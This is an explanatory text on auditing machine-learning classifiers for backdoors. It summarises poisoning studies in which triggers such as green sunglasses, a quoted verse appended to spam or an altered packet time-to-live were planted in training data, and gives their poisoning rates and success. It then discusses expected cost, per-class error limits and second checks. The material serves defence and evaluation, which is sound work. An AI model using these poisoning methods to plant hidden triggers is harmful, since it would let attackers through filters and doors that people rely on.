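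An inspector of a face recogniser should test it on photographs of people in hats, scarves and glasses, and check whether any accessory sends many different people to the same name. The inspector can also search for the trigger object directly. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, describe a method whose top five candidates included the real trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force.

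### A backdoored spam filter

A spam filter has two labels, and its two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. The user may never see a legitimate message that the filter marks as spam, while spam that gets through is usually a nuisance and occasionally a successful fraud. An attacker wants spam to get through, so the target class is legitimate mail.

In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) trained filters on a public collection of emails. They added a trigger to 10% of the training spam and relabelled those messages as legitimate. The trigger was a short text at the end of the message, where many people put a quotation. The table gives averages over five runs for the first trigger, a joke verse. Precision and recall are for the spam class.

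| | Clean filter | Backdoored filter |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail delivered | 594 | 600 |
| Legitimate mail marked as spam | 10 | 4 |
| Spam delivered | 9 | 11 |
| Spam caught | 148 | 145 |
| Precision | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Recall | 94.3% | 92.9% |
| Triggered spam delivered | 12.1% | 100% |

The backdoored filter delivered two more spam messages out of 157 than the clean filter did. An attack that relabels spam as legitimate would be expected to have this effect, but the difference is too small to be evidence of one. The backdoored filter also lost six fewer legitimate messages, which is about the clean filter's standard deviation between runs (6.3).

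The second trigger, a quotation from Blaise Pascal, gave the opposite result. The backdoored filter caught 149 of 157 spam messages (94.9% recall), and its precision was also 94.9%. The clean filter's overall accuracy implies that it caught only about 142, or roughly 91%. Someone who compared the two confusion matrices might well have preferred the backdoored filter, even though it let through 99.4% of spam containing the trigger.

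Even the clean filters delivered more spam with the texts attached. The share that got through rose from 6% to 12% with the joke verse and to 25% with Pascal's quotation. This is the kind of natural weakness that TrojAI found in image classifiers, though it is mild compared with the backdoor.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. To weigh them differently, let $\pi_i$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $i$, $R_{ij}$ the probability that the model labels such an input $j$, and $C_{ij}$ the cost of doing so. The expected cost per input is

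$$\text{EC}=\sum_i\sum_j \pi_i\,R_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Correct answers normally have zero cost, so $C_{ii}=0$. If every mistake has a cost of 1, the expected cost equals the error rate, as *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* points out. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) reports that NIST uses expected cost in its evaluations of speaker recognition. The paper recommends taking the shares $\pi_i$ from the intended use, because a test set may have a different mix of classes. People who know the application have to set the costs.

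Suppose that 20% of the people who approach a door are authorised. Turning one of them away costs 1, and admitting a stranger costs 100. Two invented recognisers are both 99.2% accurate:

| | Authorised people rejected | Strangers admitted | Accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 4% | 0% | 99.2% | $0.2\times0.04\times1=0.008$ |
| Recogniser B | 0% | 1% | 99.2% | $0.8\times0.01\times100=0.8$ |

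Each makes 80 mistakes in 10,000 attempts, but B's cost a hundred times as much. A buyer who compares accuracies can't choose between them.

The relative harm of the two errors also determines the probability at which a classifier should act. Suppose marking a legitimate message as spam is ten times as harmful as delivering spam, and the filter gives a message probability $p$ of being spam. Marking the message has an expected harm of $10(1-p)$ and delivering it has an expected harm of $p$, so the filter should mark it only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives thresholds of this kind for medical classifiers and adjusts them for how common each class is.

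Expected cost doesn't reveal a backdoor any better than the confusion matrix it comes from. At the same ten-to-one cost ratio, the clean spam filter in the table above has a total cost of $10\times10+9=109$ on its test set, and the backdoored one has a total of $4\times10+11=51$. The backdoored filter appears to have less than half the cost because the test set contains no triggered spam.

### Attacks on a rare class

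Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, published per-class results both with and without the trigger. Their classifier labels records of network traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger is an unusual value of the time-to-live, a counter in each packet of data. In the training data its highest value was normally between 62 and 64, and the attacker set it to 66. A second version also set the lowest value to 61. In both cases the attacker poisoned 1% of the data. The figures show the percentage of records that the backdoored classifiers labelled correctly:

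| | One-value trigger absent | One-value trigger present | Two-value trigger absent | Two-value trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 99.29 | 97.79 | 99.37 | 97.68 |
| Benign | 99.48 | 99.98 | 99.57 | 99.99 |
| Malicious | 91.34 | 5.19 | 90.91 | 0.00 |

The first trigger cut recall for malicious traffic from 91% to 5%, but overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The figures imply that malicious records made up about 2.3% of the test set. Dahme (2026) notes in *Poisoned Acoustics* that the collapse of one class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. If a missed attack costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost per record rises about elevenfold, from about 0.2 to 2.2.

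An operator would see the right-hand figures only after the attacker had used the trigger, and only if the traffic was correctly labeled. The table also has no classifier trained on clean data, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor lowered recall on malicious traffic that lacked the trigger.

Malware detectors have the same problem even when a test contains equal numbers of both classes. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data without changing any labels. One of their backdoored detectors was 97.9% accurate on 200,000 clean programs, half of them malware, so it misclassified at most 4.2% of either class. Of the malware that an unpoisoned detector caught, the backdoored detector classified 98.9% as benign when the trigger was present.

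In real traffic and mail, the harmless class is usually the larger one, which may help the attacker. *RPP* (2026) relabelled triggered images from nine small classes as the largest class. It found that, at the same poisoning rate, networks trained on uneven data were easier to backdoor than those trained on balanced data.

### Auditing a privileged class

When face recognition controls a door, by contrast, the target is the privileged class, and it is rare. One authorised person may have only a handful of test photographs, so an inspector can't measure recall for that person well. Even a few dozen images leave wide uncertainty. In *MelanomaNet* (2025), a skin-lesion classifier with no known backdoor, the rarest class was a harmless growth called dermatofibroma, with 36 of the 3,800 test images. The classifier recognised 31 of them, a recall of 86%, but the true figure could be anywhere from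 about 70% to 95%.

For security, target-focused error, the share of all test inputs that wrongly receive a given label, matters more than recall. If the recogniser fails to recognise an authorised person, that person has to try again or call a guard. The dangerous mistake is giving the authorised person's label to someone else's photograph, and the test usually contains plenty of other people with which to measure this. *MelanomaNet* wrongly used the label "dermatofibroma" 19 times, so its target-focused error for that class was 0.5%, with a 95% range of about 0.3% to 0.8%. This estimate is much more precise than the estimate of recall from the same test.

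Those 19 mistakes reduced precision, the share of "dermatofibroma" labels that were right, to only 62%. If the test had contained ten times as many real cases, the same 19 mistakes would have left precision at about 94%. In face recognition, whether a model met a limit on precision would therefore depend on how many pictures of the authorised person were in the test.

Target-focused error can miss a backdoor that affects only one source class, because it adds up mistakes from every source class. If a backdoor lets in only one person out of 75, much as some attacks cause only stop signs to be misread as speed limits, the total may barely change. The inspector should therefore check each cell in the authorised person's column as well as the sum, although the small number of images per cell is again a problem.

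Often a cell contains no errors at all. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be about 0.6% after 500 trials with no errors. At that rate, if 2,000 strangers approach the door each day, about 12 would get in.

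The trials must be independent, and photographs of the same person are not. Fifty photographs each of ten people are a much weaker test than one photograph each of 500 people, because they give the inspector strong evidence about those ten and very little about anyone else. To bound the share of people whom the recogniser would regularly mistake for the authorised person, the inspector must set $n$ to the number of people, which is only 10, and the exact formula then gives an upper limit of 26%.

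### Limits, test sizes and second checks

Expected cost and the rule of three together give a way to plan an audit. Suppose that the owner of the invented door will accept an expected cost of at most 0.01 per attempt from each kind of mistake. The limit for each error rate is then

$$R_{ij}\le\frac{0.01}{\pi_i\,C_{ij}}$$

The limit is $0.01/0.2=5\%$ for authorised people turned away and $0.01/80$, or 1 in 8,000, for strangers admitted. Even if the recogniser makes no mistakes in the test, the inspector needs 60 trials with authorised people and 24,000 with strangers to show that it meets both limits. Almost all the test photographs should therefore be of strangers. This conclusion needs no experiment, but it is only as reliable as the assumed costs.

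Experiments support setting limits for each class. In one test by Song and colleagues, repairing a backdoored network raised its overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. The repair would have passed a limit set only on overall accuracy.

Using the same limit for every cell of the confusion matrix won't work, because clean models confuse some pairs of classes much more than others. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), networks trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer and 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats. A 2% limit would reject a clean network for its dog-to-cat errors, but would let the truck-to-deer error rate rise twentyfold. Each limit needs a baseline from clean models. If the baseline is already higher than the owner can tolerate, the model is unsuitable, whether or not anyone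 tampered with it.

An inspector who compares a suspect model with a reference model can also divide the significance level unevenly. With ten classes, the usual correction for multiple comparisons splits 5% equally among 90 cells. The inspector can instead give half of it to the nine cells that lead into the privileged class. The overall chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, provided the inspector chooses this split before looking at the results. For an 80% chance of detecting a given change, those nine cells then need about 20% fewer images, and the other 81 need about 8% more. These figures are also calculated, and the gain is modest compared with collecting more photographs.

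None of these measures can detect a trigger that is absent from the test. That is the best reason to require a second check, such as a card or a code, before granting the privilege. An intruder has to pass both checks, so the chance of getting in can't be higher than the chance of passing the second, even if the two tend to fail together. If a bandana fools the recogniser 98% of the time and an intruder has a 1% chance of guessing the code, at most 1% of attempts succeed.

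A second check that also uses a neural network may have a backdoor too. Many face recognisers first run a detector that decides whether the camera is pointed at a live person or a photograph. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) replaced 60% of the live faces in one detector's training set with almost identical poisoned copies. The detector then accepted the attacker's chosen fake every time, while its average error rate fell from 2.56% to 1.98%. This average is the mean of the rate at which the detector accepts fakes and the rate at which it rejects live people. The rate for fakes could have been anywhere from zero to 3.96%, so a buyer would need to see it separately.

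Second checks also reject some legitimate users. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) had several AI models that can interpret images vote on whether a face photograph contained a trigger. The vote wrongly rejected 5 of 90 clean photographs in one collection and 1 of 83 in another. Those error rates would be reasonable in the hypothetical door example, where admitting a stranger is treated as 100 times worse than rejecting an authorised person. They might not be reasonable for a spam filter, where losing real mail is the more serious mistake.
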